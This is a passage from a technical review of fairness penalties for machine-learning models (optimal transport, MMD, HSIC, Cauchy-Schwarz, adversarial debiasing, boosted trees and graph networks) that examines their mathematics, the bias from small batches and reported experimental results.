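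$$\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\min_\pi\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}(z_i-z'_j)^2+\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\log\frac{\pi_{ij}}{p_iq_j}.$$

The second sum is the entropy term, which penalises sharp one-to-one matchings. An algorithm finds the minimum by rescaling the rows and columns of a table in turn until their totals are right. The blur creates a problem, since two identical groups now have a positive distance, and minimising it would pull their predictions together for no reason. Subtracting each group's distance to itself removes this effect:

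$$S_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,P)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(Q,Q).$$

The divergence approaches $W_2^2$ (3.67 in the worked example) as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, and the squared mean gap (1 in the example) as $\varepsilon$ grows. With a large $\varepsilon$, a penalty meant to match whole distributions can therefore do little more than match their means.

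When each prediction is a single number, sorting is exact and takes less computation. In the classification experiments of *Metrizing Fairness*, a method with a Sinkhorn penalty took 416 seconds to train on a drug-use dataset and 2,299 seconds on COMPAS. A method with a kernel penalty took 7 and 10 seconds on the same datasets and had almost the same trade-off between accuracy and parity. The Sinkhorn method ran out of memory on the Adult data. The optimisers may explain some of the difference in speed, since the Sinkhorn method used gradient descent and the kernel method used small batches.

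Maximum mean discrepancy also works on predictions, with the same formula as for representations. The developer then has to choose a bandwidth in the units of the target. The energy distance avoids this choice by using plain distances:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}|Z_0-Z_1|-\mathbb{E}|Z_0-Z_0'|-\mathbb{E}|Z_1-Z_1'|=2\int\big(F_0(t)-F_1(t)\big)^2dt.$$

Here $Z_a$ and $Z_a'$ are the predictions for two people drawn independently from group $a$. The left-hand side is a form of squared MMD, up to a constant factor. The right-hand side adds up the squared difference in selection rates over all cut-offs and equals 10/9 in the worked example.

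### Penalties on dependence

Other penalties measure how strongly the prediction depends on the sensitive attribute. They do not require separate groups, which helps when the attribute is continuous, such as age.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses one kernel for predictions and another for attributes. For $n$ people, let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity of two predictions and $L_{ij}$ the similarity of the same two people's attributes. Subtract the row and column averages from each table and add back its overall average, which gives $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$. The usual estimate is

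$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}.$$

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is large when people with similar sensitive attributes also get similar predictions. With Gaussian kernels, its population value is zero only if the predictions and sensitive attributes are independent. *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) places HSIC in a general framework for regression and notes that it can handle several sensitive variables together.

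For two groups, with an attribute kernel that is 1 for members of the same group and 0 otherwise, HSIC is simply MMD in another form:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=2r_0^2r_1^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2.$$

The factor depends on the group shares $r_0$ and $r_1$. It is 0.125 when the groups are equal in size and 0.0045 when the minority makes up 5 per cent of the data. The same penalty weight is about 28 times weaker in the second case, so a developer cannot reuse it on a dataset with different group shares.

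A joint penalty is necessary if gaps between combinations of attributes matter. Suppose a model predicts 60 for White men and non-White women, and 40 for White women and non-White men, with all four groups equally large. Men and women then have the same distribution of predictions, half 60 and half 40, as do White and non-White people. Separate penalties for gender and race would both be zero, but HSIC with a kernel on the combination would be positive.

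The Cramér-von Mises coefficient compares cumulative curves. In its standard form, for two groups and predictions without ties, it is

$$\xi=6\,r_0r_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[(F_0(T)-F_1(T))^2\big],$$

where $T$ is the prediction for a randomly chosen person. The energy distance integrates the same squared difference along the score scale, whereas this coefficient averages it over people. Like the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, it therefore ignores units and how far apart the predictions are. Gimó, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Independence-based Fairness via CvM Regularization*, use a bounded, differentiable version as a penalty and report that it lowered parity gaps on both small and large tabular datasets.

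Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, propose a penalty built from the same average similarities as MMD. If $s_{00}$ and $s_{11}$ are the average similarities within the groups and $s_{01}$ is the average between them, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=s_{00}+s_{11}-2s_{01},\qquad D_{CS}=\log s_{00}+\log s_{11}-2\log s_{01}.$$

The logarithms matter most when the groups are far apart. For two single predictions at a distance $d$, a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth $\sigma$ gives $\mathrm{MMD}^2=2-2e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$ and $D_{CS}=d^2/\sigma^2$. When $d$ is ten times the bandwidth, the gradient of MMD is almost zero, while the gradient of the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is still growing with $d$. A badly chosen bandwidth is therefore less likely to stall training with the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence.

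Liu and colleagues instead prove that for normal distributions the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure based on ratios of probabilities, and they call this a tighter bound. But this means that a small Kullback-Leibler divergence guarantees a small Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, not the reverse, so minimising the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence may leave the Kullback-Leibler divergence large.

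The table compares the penalties for a batch of $B$ people. The kernel entries assume a Gaussian kernel.

| Penalty | What it detects | Computing cost | Several groups or a continuous attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared mean gap | Different means | $B$ | Several groups; a continuous attribute needs a second model |
| Means and spreads | Different means or standard deviations | $B$ | Several groups; a continuous attribute needs a second model |
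| Sorted $W_1$ or $W_2$ | Any difference in distribution | $B\log B$ | Several groups; a continuous attribute needs bins |
| Sinkhorn | Any difference, but weakly for shape if $\varepsilon$ is large | $B^2$ per iteration | Several groups; a continuous attribute needs bins |
| MMD or energy distance | Any difference in distribution | $B^2$ | Several groups; a continuous attribute needs bins |
| HSIC | Any dependence | $B^2$ | Both |
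| Cramér-von Mises | Any dependence | $B\log B$, or $B^2$ with smoothed curves | Both in principle |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | Any difference in distribution | $B^2$ | Both, if it compares the joint distribution with independence |

### Why small batches distort the penalty

Neural networks usually train on small batches, and a batch may contain only a few members of the minority group. *Metrizing Fairness* proves that the penalty calculated from a sample is on average at least as large as the true penalty. The proof covers $W_1$, MMD and other distances that are calculated by finding the function, within a given family, that best separates the groups. In a small sample, that function also picks up chance differences between the groups.

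The bias would be harmless if it only added a constant to the loss, but it also changes the gradient. Take the squared mean gap, a batch of 64 with six minority members, and two groups whose best predictions already have the same mean and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The true gap is zero, but the expected squared gap in the batch is $\sigma^2(1/58+1/6)\approx0.18\sigma^2$. As with the biased estimate of MMD, the model can reduce this by making its predictions less spread out. If it multiplies the minority's deviations from the mean by $c$, the terms of the expected loss that depend on $c$ are

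$$\sigma^2\Big[\tfrac{6}{64}(1-c)^2+\lambda\,\tfrac{c^2}{6}\Big].$$

With $\lambda=1$, the minimum is at $c=0.36$, so training would remove almost two thirds of the spread in the minority's predictions even though there is no gap to close. The same calculation for the majority gives $c=0.98$. Both results assume that the model can rescale each group's predictions separately, which requires features that identify the group well. The example still shows that a penalty meant to help a minority can make its predictions less informative.

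The correction is to omit each person's comparison with themselves, as in the unbiased estimate of MMD. Statisticians call such an average over distinct people a U-statistic. For the squared mean gap, it gives

$$(\bar z_0-\bar z_1)^2-\frac{s_0^2}{n_0}-\frac{s_1^2}{n_1},$$

where $\bar z_a$ and $s_a^2$ are the batch mean and sample variance of group $a$. The subtracted terms cancel the expected noise exactly. The same omission corrects the squared MMD and the energy distance, and under mild conditions it also makes their gradients unbiased. It does not work for sorted Wasserstein distances, because the pairing depends on the whole batch, or for the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, because the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is itself biased.

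The corrected formula requires at least two people from each group. When records arrive one at a time, *Metrizing Fairness* adds records to a batch until it meets this condition. That stopping rule distorts the average prediction error, so the method reweights the errors to compensate. With a stored dataset, the developer can instead draw a fixed number of records from each group.

A simulated regression task with a changing target shows the effect. With batches of four, the uncorrected method stopped improving after about 500 records, while its loss was still high. With batches of 50, it kept improving beyond 4,000 records but learned more slowly. The corrected method did best with batches of four. These results are averages over only five runs.

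Drawing equal numbers from each group also reduces the noise. With 32 people from each group in a batch, the expected squared gap between identical groups falls from $0.18\sigma^2$ to $0.06\sigma^2$. The developer should then weight the prediction errors by the groups' population shares, unless the aim is to give both groups equal weight. Alternatively, the developer can use an ordinary batch for the prediction error and a larger, balanced one for the penalty. None of these methods adds information about the minority. If the training data contain only 50 minority members, an unbiased gradient closes the gap for those 50 people, but the gap for new people may differ.

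### Experiments with prediction penalties

Evidence on regression is scarce. *Metrizing Fairness* compared the corrected energy distance with the penalties of Berk and colleagues on three regression datasets. It scored each method by the area under the curve of $R^2$ against the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, averaged over ten runs, where higher is better.

| Data | Berk and colleagues, individual penalty | Berk and colleagues, group penalty | Energy distance, linear model | Energy distance, neural network |
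|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' mathematics grades | 0.531 | 0.430 | 0.624 | 0.634 |
| Pupils' Portuguese grades | 0.679 | 0.642 | 0.733 | 0.704 |
| US crime rates | 0.357 | 0.503 | 0.517 | 0.541 |

The linear models provide the fairest comparison, because Berk and colleagues' method is also linear. On the crime data, the energy distance had a small advantage over their group penalty, but training took 11 seconds instead of 168. Their penalties mainly compare people with similar outcomes, so a measure of full parity favours the energy distance.

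An early classification study, *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (2019), introduced a framework called MinDiff. It penalises differences between groups in predicted probabilities among people whose true outcome is negative, to equalise false positive rates rather than achieve demographic parity. It needs group labels for only some of the training records and none at prediction time. On the Adult data, a network without a penalty was 84.5 per cent accurate, with a gap of 0.12 in false positive rates. An MMD penalty cut the gap to below 0.01 while keeping accuracy above 83 per cent. An older penalty on correlation could not bring the gap below 0.02. The study suggests that the correlation penalty matches means and variances, but it matches only means, since the correlation with a two-valued label is zero whenever the two groups'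 means are equal.

The study also tested the penalties in a production classifier. One group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the other's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD, which is still a large gap. Performance on the main task did not drop.

Liu and colleagues tested the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty only on binary classification, in work later published as *Fairness via Independence* (2026). The table gives averages over ten runs for two of their tasks, in percentages and percentage points. The equal-opportunity gap is the difference in true positive rates.

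| Penalty | Adult, gender: accuracy | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap | COMPAS, race: accuracy | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 16.5 | 8.4 | 67.0 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Mean gap | 82.4 | 1.3 | 20.2 | 65.0 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| MMD | 81.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 64.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| HSIC | 82.9 | 2.7 | 18.5 | 64.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Mutual information | 81.8 | 0.7 | 12.5 | 67.2 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
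| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 65.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

On the Adult data, the simple mean-gap penalty left a smaller parity gap than the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty but gave lower accuracy. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty's main advantage was in equal opportunity, which the other penalties made worse. On COMPAS, it left the smallest gaps in both parity and equal opportunity.

Comparing methods at different accuracies can mislead, so Liu and colleagues also varied the penalty weight. Their method had the smallest parity gap at most levels of accuracy. But the MMD penalty in this comparison acts on representations, while the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty acts on predictions, so the results do not show which works better when both are applied to the same quantity. The models also take the group label as an input, which many developers cannot use.

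### Wasserstein penalties in boosted trees

Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026), in *OT-FairBoost*, add the $W_2^2$ penalty to gradient boosting. Each round of boosting fits a small tree using the slope and curvature of the loss at every record's current prediction. For a person in group 0 with prediction $z$, the penalty contributes

$$\text{slope}=\frac{2}{n_0}\big(z-T(z)\big),\qquad \text{curvature}=\frac{2}{n_0},\qquad T(z)=F_1^{-1}\big(F_0(z)\big),$$

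where $T(z)$ is the prediction at the same rank in the other group. The method treats the other group's predictions as fixed during each round. It compares the groups across the training records instead of in small batches, which avoids most of the batch bias.

Trees create a different problem, because everyone in the same leaf gets the same prediction. Suppose two people in group 0 both have a prediction of 5, and the predictions in group 1 are 4 and 8. The best common value for the tied pair is 6. But $F_0(5)=1$, so the formula assigns both people group 1's highest prediction, 8, instead of 6. Shilova and colleagues show that this error disappears in large samples. Smoothing the curves should also help, since a smoothed $F_0(5)$ of about one half would correspond to the middle of group 1's predictions, near 6.

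The method was tested on crime rates in 1,994 US communities, divided into two groups by the share of Black residents. The table gives averages over five folds, with all measures multiplied by 100.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | $W_2$ | Needs the group label for predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | 9.0 | 67.0 | 30.1 | No |
| OT-FairBoost | 13.3 | 9.7 | 1.4 | No |
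| $W_2$ post-processing | 14.0 | 5.9 | 1.4 | Yes |
| $W_1$ post-processing | 17.9 | 75.8 | 1.6 | Yes |

OT-FairBoost almost eliminated the gap but raised the error by nearly half. The evidence suggests that it did about as well as $W_2$ post-processing, without needing the group label for new predictions. This is a weaker claim than Shilova and colleagues' conclusion that their method has the best trade-off. The two methods' errors differed by 0.7, which is less than the variation across folds (1.2 for OT-FairBoost), and post-processing left a smaller Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. Shilova and colleagues also tried 100 settings per method and reported the one with the best combined score, which tends to make results look better than they would on new data. They do not report errors by group, so the table does not show which groups' predictions became less accurate.

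They argue that post-processing is generally suboptimal because it acts on a frozen model. This is wrong for squared error if the frozen model is the best unconstrained predictor and the label is available, because the rank adjustment is then optimal. The experiment measures absolute error and uses estimated models, so either method could perform better.

$W_1$ post-processing has a tiny $W_2$ but a larger Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance than the unadjusted model. This would happen if it gave nearly everyone the same prediction, with one group's predictions slightly above the other's. This gap would be negligible in crime-rate units, but a cut-off within it would separate the groups almost completely. Near-constant predictions would also explain the high error.

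On a classification dataset of more than a million advertising records, OT-FairBoost reduced the parity gap only slightly, from 1.35 to 1.30 percentage points. Training took 243 seconds, compared with 12 for ordinary boosting.

Post-processing does not always need the group label. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* derives an adjustment that uses features alone. It first estimates

$$\Delta(x)=\frac{P(A=0\mid x)}{r_0}-\frac{P(A=1\mid x)}{r_1},$$

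which is positive for features more typical of group 0 and negative for features more typical of group 1. It then matches people with positive values to people with negative values and moves their predictions towards each other. Under the $W_2^2$ penalty, the first person in a matched pair moves by the fraction $\lambda|\Delta_1|/(1+\lambda|\Delta_1|+\lambda|\Delta_2|)$ of the distance between their predictions. People whose features carry little information about their group therefore keep almost the same prediction.

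A simpler approach is to guess each person's group and apply the ordinary adjustment using that guess, but in a simulated example this left the original gap in place. Shilova and colleagues did not compare OT-FairBoost with an adjustment that works without group labels, so it remains unclear whether changing the training is worth the effort for a developer who lacks them.

### Constraints instead of a penalty

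Agarwal and colleagues replace the penalty weight with a limit on the gap. The developer chooses how far each group's cumulative curve may be from the curve for the whole population. This limits the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance directly, which gradient methods struggle to do.

The method turns regression into classification. It rescales outcomes and predictions to the range from 0 to 1 and rounds the predictions to a grid of $N$ values. Each prediction then becomes a series of yes/no answers, one for each grid value $z$, to whether the prediction is at least $z$. If the loss is half the squared error, a "yes" at $z$ has a penalty of about $z-y$, where $y$ is the outcome. For someone with an outcome of 0.7, the penalty for a "yes" is −0.2 at $z=0.5$ and 0.2 at $z=0.9$, so the total penalty is lowest when the answers are "yes" up to 0.7 and "no" above it. Parity means that each group has the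 same share of "yes" answers at every grid value.

The algorithm repeatedly trains a classifier that accepts a separate penalty for each record. Between rounds, it changes the penalty for a "yes" for any group whose share is too high or too low at some value. Rounding adds at most $1/N$ to the loss. The approach works with many kinds of model, and new predictions need the group label only if it is one of the features. However, each prediction comes from one of several fitted models, picked at random, so two applicants with identical features can get different predictions.

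## Whether fixed penalties are steadier than an adversary

A fixed penalty should be steadier than an adversary because an adversary's measure of the gap shifts as its weights change. Training should therefore converge more reliably, and repeated runs should end with more similar gaps. Most of the evidence comes from classification, and the few regression experiments rarely compare the two approaches directly.

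### How alternating training goes wrong

An adversary that lags behind the model can make the gap swing back and forth. Take the earlier example of two equally large groups whose best predictions are 10 apart, where narrowing the gap to $\delta$ adds $(10-\delta)^2/4$ to the error. Suppose the adversary has a single weight $u$ between −1 and 1, and its score is $u$ times the gap. Training then tries to solve

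$$\min_\delta\;\max_{-1\le u\le1}\;\tfrac14(10-\delta)^2+\lambda u\delta.$$

The best $u$ is 1 for a positive gap and −1 for a negative one, which makes the penalty $\lambda|\delta|$. As before, this closes the gap if $\lambda$ is at least 5. But gradient training moves $u$ only a little at a time. With a step size of $\eta$, each step changes both numbers at once:

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\eta\Big[\tfrac12(10-\delta)-\lambda u\Big],\qquad u\leftarrow u+\eta\lambda\delta,$$

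and returns $u$ to the nearest limit if it goes beyond 1 or −1.

With $\lambda=10$, $\eta=0.05$ and a starting weight of $u=0$, the gap falls from 10 to zero in about 28 steps. At that point $u$ is still 1, so the gap keeps falling to about −0.7. Then $u$ turns negative and pushes the gap back up, past zero to about 1.4. This cycle repeats every 16 steps, so the final gap depends on when the developer stops training.

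Near zero, the swings shrink only if $\eta<1/(2\lambda^2)$, which is 0.005 here, so a stronger penalty needs much smaller steps. Even at the best step size, halving the swings takes about 2,200 steps. With the original step size of 0.05, the fixed penalty $\lambda\delta^2$ settles at a gap of 0.24 within a few steps. Lag explains only part of this difference. If the developer calculated $|\delta|$ exactly, the gap would still jump between about −0.25 and 0.75, because the slope of $|\delta|$ does not shrink near zero.

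Updating the adversary several times for each model update reduces the lag, but it can also make the adversary too strong. If the adversary assigns probability $p$ to a person's true group, the slope of its cross-entropy loss with respect to its raw score has size $1-p$. This slope is 0.4 at $p=0.6$ and 0.001 at $p=0.999$. The model therefore gets almost no information about how to hide the group when the adversary identifies it most easily.

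A weak adversary makes a model look fairer than it is. Suppose a model predicts 40 for half of group A, 60 for the other half, and 50 for everyone in group B. If the groups are the same size, a logistic regression that tries to identify group from the prediction can't get its cross-entropy below 0.69, which is the value for guessing and so indicates parity. An adversary that also receives the prediction's squared distance from 50 can identify everyone's group.

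Developers can look for such gaps by training a new adversary once the model is finished. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, build this check into a method for binary classification. They train the adversary on one part of the data, apply it to another, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the parity gap. If the bound exceeds the user's tolerance, the method returns no model. They consider this more reliable than training the model and adversary together. However, their guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, which a trained network only approximates, so the check can still miss a gap. The same check works for models trained with fixed penalties.

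### What an adversary can find that a fixed kernel misses

An adversary has the advantage of learning which differences matter. Suppose a representation has 50 coordinates. Both groups have the same standard normal distribution in 49 of them, while the last is always 0 in one group and 1 in the other. That coordinate alone is enough to identify the group perfectly.

A Gaussian kernel gives all coordinates equal weight. With the bandwidth set to the median distance between people, about 10, the squared MMD is only 0.006. In a batch with 32 people from each group, the upward bias of the simple estimate is 0.024, four times the true value. The unbiased estimate removes this bias but not the random variation. An adversary can put all its weight on the last coordinate. A developer could give that coordinate more weight in the kernel, but only after finding out that it reveals the group.

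### Evidence from classification

The *Fair Fairness Benchmark* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compares fixed penalties with adversarial training, but only for yes/no outcomes and two groups. It covers 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets of tables and images, which took 14,428 hours of GPU time. The fixed penalties included gaps in average predictions, mutual information and HSIC.

They also tested two adversarial methods. In AdvDebias, the adversary is trained to recover the group from the model's predictions. In LAFTR, it is trained to recover the group from an internal representation, and another part of the network must be able to reconstruct the record from that same representation. Both methods use gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the model, so the same signal improves the adversary and trains the model to make the group harder to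 recover.

HSIC had the best overall trade-off between accuracy and fairness, though it did less well on images than on tabular data. AdvDebias produced scattered results with no consistent trade-off curve, even with gradient reversal. Increasing the penalty weight reliably reduced the parity gap for most other methods, but AdvDebias was hard to control this way.

These results favour fixed penalties, but they do not show that every adversary is unstable. LAFTR had the steadiest fairness curves of any method during training, but it also left the largest parity gap in Deka and Sutherland's transfer experiment.

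On tabular and image data, fairness also fluctuated more than accuracy for methods in general. Some of this variation occurs even without a fairness method. Over ten runs of ordinary training on the German credit data, which has 1,000 records, accuracy averaged 75.4 per cent (standard deviation 2.0) and the parity gap between men and women averaged 7.4 percentage points (standard deviation 4.4). An unstable gap in a small dataset is therefore weak evidence against adversarial training unless the ordinary model's gap is much steadier.

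Han, Chi and colleagues are inconsistent about text. They write that the pattern reverses, with accuracy less stable than fairness, but in a figure caption they describe fairness as more variable. Their text results on the trade-off cover only fixed penalties, so they can't be used to compare fixed penalties with an adversary.

The researchers got more stable fairness results by lowering the learning rate during training and stopping once the rate fell below 0.00001. This fits the worked example, where smaller steps reduce the swings.

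Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, report that fixed penalties based on HSIC and MMD can perform well with careful tuning but are sensitive to the type of network and the task. This matches the drop in HSIC's performance on images.

Liu and colleagues report that HSIC and Kullback-Leibler penalties are more sensitive to small changes in a model's weights than their Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is. Their evidence is contour plots in which they interpret a smaller inner contour as greater robustness. But at equal contour levels, a smaller contour around a minimum normally means the loss rises faster, so the plots are weak support for their claim.

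### Evidence from regression

Chi and colleagues tested two adversarial methods aimed at accuracy parity on five datasets, averaging results over ten random seeds. Only three of the datasets were natural regression tasks. The targets in the other two, Adult and COMPAS, have just two values, which the researchers treated as numbers.

CENET uses the cross-entropy adversary described earlier. WassersteinNet replaces it with a critic, a network $k$ that outputs a score instead of a group probability:

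$$\min_{g,h}\max_k\;\mathrm{MSE}\big(h(g(X)),Y\big)+\lambda\Big|\mathbb{E}[k(Z,Y)\mid A=0]-\mathbb{E}[k(Z,Y)\mid A=1]\Big|.$$

If the critic's scores for any two inputs can differ by no more than the distance between those inputs, the largest possible difference between the groups' average scores equals $W_1$. An advantage of $W_1$ is that it keeps falling as the groups approach each other. If everyone in one group is at 0 and everyone in the other is at $d$, then $W_1=d$. The total variation distance, which CENET approximates, is 1 for every $d$ above zero, so moving the groups closer doesn't reduce it until they coincide.

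The results agree with this reasoning. WassersteinNet was better than CENET at reducing the error gap. Raising CENET's penalty weight failed to reduce the gap on the Adult, crime and insurance data, and CENET also lost considerable accuracy on the Adult and crime data. Chi and colleagues attribute CENET's problems to unstable training with a noisy approximation to the best adversary. For both methods, larger penalty weights generally made the error gap and $R^2$ vary more between runs.

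Even so, the two methods together achieved the best trade-offs on four of the five datasets. On the Law School data, reducing the error gap greatly lowered their accuracy. The comparison included a limit on each group's error and a limit on how well the sensitive attribute linearly predicts the output, but no MMD or HSIC penalty. It therefore shows that one adversary can be steadier than another, but it didn't test whether such a fixed penalty would have been steadier than both.

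In an experiment on the Law School data, Zhao aimed for demographic parity and applied a similar critic to the representation alone. The table gives each average over five runs, followed by its reported spread.

| Penalty weight | Overall error | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | Difference between the groups' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.034 ± 0.005 | 0.296 ± 0.044 | 0.011 ± 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 ± 0.004 | 0.222 ± 0.037 | 0.011 ± 0.003 |
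| 1 | 0.030 ± 0.000 | 0.116 ± 0.032 | 0.011 ± 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.034 ± 0.002 | 0.084 ± 0.073 | 0.008 ± 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.035 ± 0.001 | 0.048 ± 0.059 | 0.006 ± 0.000 |

On average, the strongest penalty removed more than 80 per cent of the parity gap while barely changing the error. But across the five runs, the spread in the gap was larger than the average gap. If the spread is a standard deviation, at least one run must have had a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance above 0.10, more than twice the average. A developer who trains the model once could easily get a much larger gap than the average in the table. The error was steady at the same setting, so a developer cannot assume the gap is stable because the error is.

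The penalized model also differs from the ordinary model in both its penalty and its weight clipping. To enforce the critic's limit, Zhao clipped the weights of both the critic and the predictor, forcing them back into a fixed range after each update. Zhao suggests that clipping the predictor may explain why the error fell at a penalty weight of 1. Without an otherwise identical model that has clipping but no penalty, we can't tell how much of the change came from clipping and how much from the penalty.

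The method uses a Wasserstein penalty, but its training is adversarial. The critic is trained to find the largest difference it can, while the model is trained to reduce that difference. A Wasserstein distance between two lists of predictions can be computed exactly by sorting, so it needs no critic. Whether a method is adversarial therefore depends on whether a second set of weights has to learn the distance during training, not on which distance it uses.

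*Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) includes a different kind of regression test, in which models predict the valence, or positive feeling, of Facebook posts on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers measured accuracy by the correlation between predictions and true scores, and fairness by how similar this correlation was for posts by men and posts by women. Higher values are better in both columns.

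| Method | Correlation (× 100) | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 63.4 ± 2.5 | 85.2 ± 0.4 |
| Penalty on loss gaps within outcome bins | 65.9 ± 0.9 | 85.1 ± 0.4 |
| Penalty on deviations from the overall loss | 65.4 ± 1.3 | 85.0 ± 0.4 |
| One adversary | 69.4 ± 0.4 | 85.8 ± 0.3 |
| Several adversaries | 69.0 ± 0.9 | 85.7 ± 0.6 |
| Iterative null-space projection | 70.5 ± 0.0 | 88.5 ± 0.0 |

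Here, the single adversary was slightly fairer than either penalty, and its accuracy varied less. The best method was null-space projection, which repeatedly fits a linear classifier to predict gender and removes the direction it uses from the representation. Han, Shen and colleagues suggest that this simple method suited the small dataset and that the deeper methods overfitted.

The researchers say that every method improved on the uncorrected model, but the two penalties improved only its accuracy, not its fairness. The experiment also provides no evidence on demographic parity, because adding 2 points to every woman's prediction would widen the mean gap without changing either group's correlation. The researchers did not test MMD or HSIC.

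Petrulionyte and colleagues provide the most direct recent comparison for regression, aiming for equal average predictions across values of continuous sensitive attributes. They first tested a simulation in which one feature's average varied with the sensitive attribute in a wave-like pattern, but the two had zero linear correlation. Another feature changed only in spread, which mean parity allows. Neither HSIC with linear kernels nor a penalty on linear predictability ($R^2$) could detect the wave-like pattern. Adversarial debiasing also failed to follow the best trade-off curve. HSIC's failure reflects the choice of kernel, since a Gaussian kernel can detect nonlinear patterns.

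They then ran the methods on 21 tabular datasets with constructed sensitive attributes, using 11 seeds for each dataset. They tried up to 90 settings for each gradient-trained method, including the adversary. At each of three limits on the gap, they counted how often each method had the lowest test error. One version of their method ranked first at every limit. Another version ranked second at the tight and loose limits, and a kernel-smoothing penalty ranked second at the middle one. The adversary never ranked in the top two. On the US crime data, both versions of their method and HSIC had the best trade-offs over most of the range.

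These results seem to favour penalties, but the winning method also trains a second network. If $f$ is the prediction and $k(A)$ is a network that tries to predict $f$ from the sensitive attribute, their penalty can be written as

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid A]\big)=\max_k\Big\{\mathrm{Var}(f)-\mathbb{E}\big[(f-k(A))^2\big]\Big\}.$$

The second network maximises this quantity by predicting $f$ accurately, while the model minimises it. With the second network held fixed, the model's gradient is the one that Petrulionyte and colleagues derive for one version of their method. The problem is mathematically a contest between two networks, although they describe it as nested optimisation. Unlike the usual adversary, the second network solves an ordinary regression problem and takes several steps before each update of the model. It also targets exactly the gap the experiment measures, whereas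 the usual adversary pushes towards full independence. The comparison is therefore better evidence for choosing the right target than for avoiding a second network.

### Networks, settings and cost per step

Fixed penalties have a clearer advantage in simplicity. The table compares the methods for a batch of $B$ people.

| Method | Networks | Settings besides the penalty weight | Extra work per step |
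|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap or sorted Wasserstein distance on predictions | One | None | $B$ or $B\log B$ |
| MMD or HSIC with a fixed kernel | One | Kernel and bandwidth | $B^2$ |
| Cross-entropy adversary | Two | The adversary's size, learning rate and updates per model update | $B$ times the adversary's size, for each update |
| Wasserstein critic with clipping | Two | The same, and the clipping range | $B$ times the critic's size, for each update |
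| Nested mean-parity penalty | Two | The second network's size, learning rate and updates per model update | $B$ times the second network's size, for each update |

Whether a fixed kernel takes less computation than an adversary depends on the batch size. Suppose the representation has 64 coordinates and the adversary has two hidden layers of 64 units, or about 8,300 weights. With a batch of 256 people, the kernel takes about 4 million multiplications to compare all pairs. One pass through the adversary takes about 2 million, so five updates of the adversary and one of the model take about 13 million, not counting calculating gradients. The kernel needs fewer multiplications up to a batch size of about 770. With a batch of 4,096, it needs about 1.1 billion, compared with 200 million for the adversary.

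A method becomes impractical if it compares the whole training set at once. The largest dataset used by Petrulionyte and colleagues had 66,666 training records, which would require a table of about 4.4 billion pairwise similarities. They avoided this by using linear kernels, which miss nonlinear patterns. Sorting the predictions still takes little computation at this size.

Jung and colleagues point out that methods that alternate between training a classifier and adjusting its constraints have to fully retrain the classifier repeatedly. They also found that these methods failed to reach the required fairness on complex image and text tasks.

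A developer can use a fixed penalty and an adversary together. *FairITR* (2026) does this for rules that choose a treatment for each patient, which is not a regression task. It adds a penalty on the covariance between each output and the sensitive attribute in case adversarial training does not converge. Like the correlation penalties described earlier, this penalty acts only on the groups' averages, so only the adversary addresses differences in spread or shape.

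## A combined system examined: FnRGNN

A developer can also combine several fixed penalties in one model. Park and Lim (2025), in *FnRGNN*, do this for numerical predictions about people in a network, and conclude that their system "reduces group disparities without sacrificing performance". If that were true in general, fixed penalties would not reduce accuracy. Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, reran FnRGNN, which they describe as the only earlier method built for fair regression on graphs. The figures in both papers are detailed enough to check much of Park and Lim's claim.

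### Three changes to a graph network

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the members of a social network and their friendships. A graph neural network makes a prediction for each node from the features of that node and its neighbours. In each layer, the network adds or averages the representations of each node's neighbours and passes the result through trained weights. After two layers, a prediction depends on friends of friends. If people mostly befriend members of their own group, this averaging makes the representations within each group more alike, which can make group differences more prominent in the predictions.

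FnRGNN first changes how much each neighbour counts. The edge between persons $i$ and $j$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_{ij}=\mathrm{sim}(x_i,x_j)\cdot e^{-\gamma\,\mathbf 1\{A_i\ne A_j\}},$$

where sim measures how similar their features are. The second factor is 1 for two people in the same group and $e^{-\gamma}$ for people in different groups. At $\gamma=1$, a neighbour from the other group counts 37 per cent as much as an equally similar neighbour from one's own.

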